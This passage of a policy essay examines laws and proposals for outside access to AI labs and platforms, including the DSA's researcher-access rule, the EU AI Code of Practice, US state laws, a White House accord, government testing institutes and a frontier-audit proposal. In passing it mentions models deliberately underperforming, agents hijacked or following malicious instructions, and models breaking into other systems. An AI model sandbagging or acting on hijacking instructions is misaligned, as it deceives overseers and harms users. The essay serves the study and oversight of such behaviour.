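The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which set out the procedure, lists many things researchers might ask for, including the data behind recommendations and the results of experiments on features before launch. Companies should also publish catalogues of their data so that researchers know what exists, but the catalogues needn't be complete. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that neither the coordinator nor the researcher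 has much chance to verify a platform's objection. Facebook's academic partners, who worked with the company without such a law, had the same difficulty.

### The first year of requests

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a real request much like the one above. Goanta, Iamnitchi and a third colleague wanted to study paid political content on TikTok after Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and on February 19 the Irish coordinator told them they had failed five of the seven conditions. The coordinator did not accept their proof that they worked at universities because the documents were in the wrong language.

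Two of the applicants had taken part in a pilot that discussed how Article 40 should work, but the team still wrote the application as they would write one for a research grant. They now see it as a legal filing that needs the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the first day. They don't blame the Irish authority, which handles most of the large platforms and has limited staff. A small university may not have legal, data protection and security specialists to spare, so the procedure could favor the same well-known institutions that labs tend to choose.

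Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said that the process was improving but that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September coordinators had still approved none, according to Bruns's report of a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). One article that month said that the research group AlgorithmWatch was already using its access to study Google's AI summaries, but AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* mentions only a request.

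Almost eleven months without an approval is a poor start, though it is too early to call the law a failure. The applicants at least received reasons they could publish and learn from. The Commission has also shown that it will enforce the simpler duty to share public data. It made a preliminary finding against Meta and TikTok in October 2025, and in December fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Nobody yet knows how a platform will respond to an order for its internal records.

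### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

Article 40 covers only platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not cover AI developers as such, but on August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this category, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

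ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers only its search function. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that this function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Whether the chat function will ever have the same duties is unsettled. They see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Vermeulen, who also co-wrote the Mozilla-supported report on researcher access, had explored ways to bring ChatGPT under the Act three years earlier.

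The lecturer and the doctoral student, who want to know whether an unreleased model underperforms on purpose, would probably get little from this, because Article 40 gives access to data. They might obtain OpenAI's records of how it tested ChatGPT's search function, but they probably could not demand a version of a model without refusal training to run their own experiments on. They would also have to connect their question to a systemic risk in the EU.

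The timetable would also be a problem. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, and an objection from the company can add 30 days, so almost five months could pass before OpenAI had to prepare anything. By then, the records might describe a model it was about to replace. They could still be useful for a study of ChatGPT's effect on news sites, which is closer to what the Act was written for.

### Rules written for AI developers

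The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with the models themselves. Its Appendix 3.5, which Charnock and colleagues quote in their September paper, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

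The Code mostly describes evaluators' access in words like "adequate" and "appropriate" and does not set a minimum depth for all evaluators. This leaves room for future methods, but it also lets a lab argue that a narrow interface was appropriate.

A separate section of the Code, on monitoring after release, is more specific. Signatories should give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and a lab's disclosure policy should not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

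This is the closest any official text comes to what the lecturer and the student need. But the developer publishes the criteria for applicants and judges the applications, so they would still need the developer's permission.

The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A lab that refuses those experts risks a fine, but the Commission decides whom to send and why.

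Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits, which begin in 2028 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law tells developers to "retain" their auditor, which suggests that they will choose and pay the auditor themselves. The same arrangement produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The law also makes large developers publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Because each developer writes its own framework, it can make compliance easier by keeping the framework vague.

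California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires no audit and contributes to outside scrutiny mainly by protecting employees who deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. "Catastrophe" here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and keep its users informed. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

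SB 53 protects an employee's report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to supervise the employee or investigate the problem. It doesn't list outside assessors such as METR, so an engineer who tells METR about a broken test may have no protection, even if the same report to the attorney general would be protected. Nor does the law clearly cover METR's own staff, who work inside the lab but are not its employees. A small amendment could add contracted assessors to both the recipients and the people protected, which would be useful given the dismissals at OpenAI.

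### The White House Accord

The US federal government has so far preferred promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it describes:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
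- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find

This is a sensible outline, and the fourth layer would give an assessor somewhere to take a complaint. But the reported terms leave out nearly everything assessors have had to negotiate: how deep the access goes, who picks the auditor, how long the work lasts and what the public may read.

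Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Accord may still have some legal effect, because American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public. A lab that advertised an outside audit it never had would be taking a legal risk, though the law offers less protection against a lab that does very little without lying about it.

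### Two government institutes

Britain and the United States have also each set up a public body that tests models itself. Both bodies get access to models through agreements with the labs, and neither is a regulator.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began inside Britain's science and technology department in 2023. It has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tests whether models can hack or help with biological and chemical weapons, whether humans could lose control of them, and whether their safeguards are weak. It publishes research, incident reports and its testing software, Inspect, which anyone can use. It also funds outside work, for instance through its Alignment Project, which has offered grants of up to £1 million along with cloud computing.

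The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Under its original name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements in August 2024 that gave it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major models before and after release. The department renamed the institute in June 2025 and shifted its focus toward national security and American competitiveness.

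Government testers can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no university has. They can also be quick. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. Combined with a known technique, the flaws let an attacker take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

The public learns much more about some evaluations than others. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model they had tested before release. Many later results have appeared mainly as a few paragraphs in the lab's own release documents. CAISI published a much more detailed evaluation of DeepSeek's Chinese models in September 2025, reporting that agents built on one of them were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American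 models. CAISI did not need permission for this evaluation because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights.

Both institutes answer to politicians, AISI to a minister accountable to Parliament and CAISI to the commerce secretary. Outside researchers have no vote in either, and neither runs a scheme through which the lecturer and the student could apply to use a lab's unreleased model. By Guston's standard, each is accountable to only one side. Governments can also change their minds, as the American request to keep unreleased models from the British institute showed. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to AISI, the institute had no legal power to demand it.

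### A proposal for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system meant to be stricter than voluntary testing and more flexible than a government inspectorate. Private auditors would use deep access to non-public information to verify what labs say about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including unreleased models that only its staff use. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

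Readers of an audit need to know how much it rules out, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the organization. They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet deliver AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organizational reasons.

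METR's autumn work at Anthropic, which drew on interviews and internal records, already had some features of AAL-2. But the scale measures what the auditor could find out, and readers of a heavily redacted report have to take much of that assurance on trust.

An audit of a live system also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If an auditor approved a set of monitors in March and the lab replaced them in April, the approval would end in April.

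The paper's proposed safeguards for independence would address several complaints about today's evaluators. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between a lab and an auditor, in either direction, would face a waiting period, which would cover an evaluator who is discussing a job with the company under review. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

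An "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), would oversee the auditors. Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its accounting firm turned out to have earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

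The paper has 48 authors, some of them at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if labs had to buy audits. The accreditation rules therefore deserve close scrutiny, because established firms can write standards that keep newcomers out. This potential conflict of interest gives little reason to doubt the paper's diagnosis, which critics of these evaluators largely share.

### Does compulsion produce box-ticking?

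The main argument for legally requiring labs to give external researchers access is fairness. When access is voluntary, labs that refuse it gain an advantage over those that grant it, and a common duty removes that advantage. A legal duty also remains in force if a chief executive loses interest, and it gives staff who favor openness an answer when colleagues ask why the company grants access.

A company that is ordered to cooperate may do as little as it can, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that audits could become "a checkbox exercise". There is some evidence of this in Europe, where the DSA requires large platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and their publication built an AI tool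 to help people search them. The conference talk that Bruns reported also described the platforms' data catalogues as still underdeveloped and superficial.

American financial audits have been compulsory for generations, and many are still weak. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks many risky audits to review, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Investors know about the problem only because the board inspects auditors' work, which supports the part of the Brundage proposal that calls for oversight of auditors.

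The bargaining model from earlier shows where a mandate can go wrong. In the case where harm from disclosure had doubled, a lab's net benefit from letting researchers publish a share *s* of their findings was

4s − 10s²

The researchers needed a share of at least 0.5 to take part, which would leave the lab with a loss of 0.5. A fine of more than 0.5 for offering less would therefore make the lab agree to that share. But if the law requires only "an outside assessment", the lab will look for an assessor who accepts 0.2, the share that suits the lab best, and will gain 0.4. The lab will then have complied with the law without giving access to the researchers who needed 0.5.

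The wording of a duty probably matters more than the size of the fine. A developer can cheaply satisfy a duty to hire an auditor, but this becomes much harder if the law requires it to give the auditor the same systems its own risk assessors use and to publish the auditor's report within 60 days. Because a detailed rule can go out of date as models change, the statute could set out the principle and a regulator could update the list of systems each year.

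A mandate could also reduce the access that labs now give voluntarily. No American law requires the access that METR has at Anthropic, and a company that hands every request to its lawyers might offer less than one that wants the assessment to succeed. The best use of law is therefore to set a minimum that labs can exceed. This would help most at labs that would otherwise offer no access.

### An auditor's rights are not a researcher's

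Most of these rules help auditors but do little for independent researchers. The DSA treats the two groups separately. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) lists annual independent audits and access for vetted researchers as two of ChatGPT's new duties.

| Rule | Who gets in | Who chooses them | What the company can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
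| DSA, yearly audit | An auditing firm | The platform | Withhold data or premises the audit needs |
| DSA, Article 40 | Researchers at research organizations | A national coordinator | Object to a request for data on more than two grounds |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators | The developer | Skip outside evaluation, unless an exception applies |
| EU AI Act | Commission staff or the experts they appoint | The Commission | Deny access to the model without risking a fine |
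| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor | Apparently the developer | Go without a yearly audit, from 2028 |
| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Nothing that anyone can enforce |

Of these, only Article 40 lets researchers take their own question to someone other than the company. An auditor checks a company against a standard or the company's own claims, so if neither covers deliberate underperformance, an honest auditor can finish the job without looking for it. The lecturer and the student can start from that question without waiting for a standard to include it, though they may be wrong about its importance.

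Auditors can see material that it would be unwise to show every qualified academic, and they return each year, so a law could have them check companies' reasons for refusing researchers. When a platform tells a coordinator that it doesn't have the requested data, the company's auditor, who already has a right to the relevant records, could check the claim and report it if it is false. An AI law could give auditors the same task whenever a lab turns a researcher away on security grounds or says that the requested test results don't exist.
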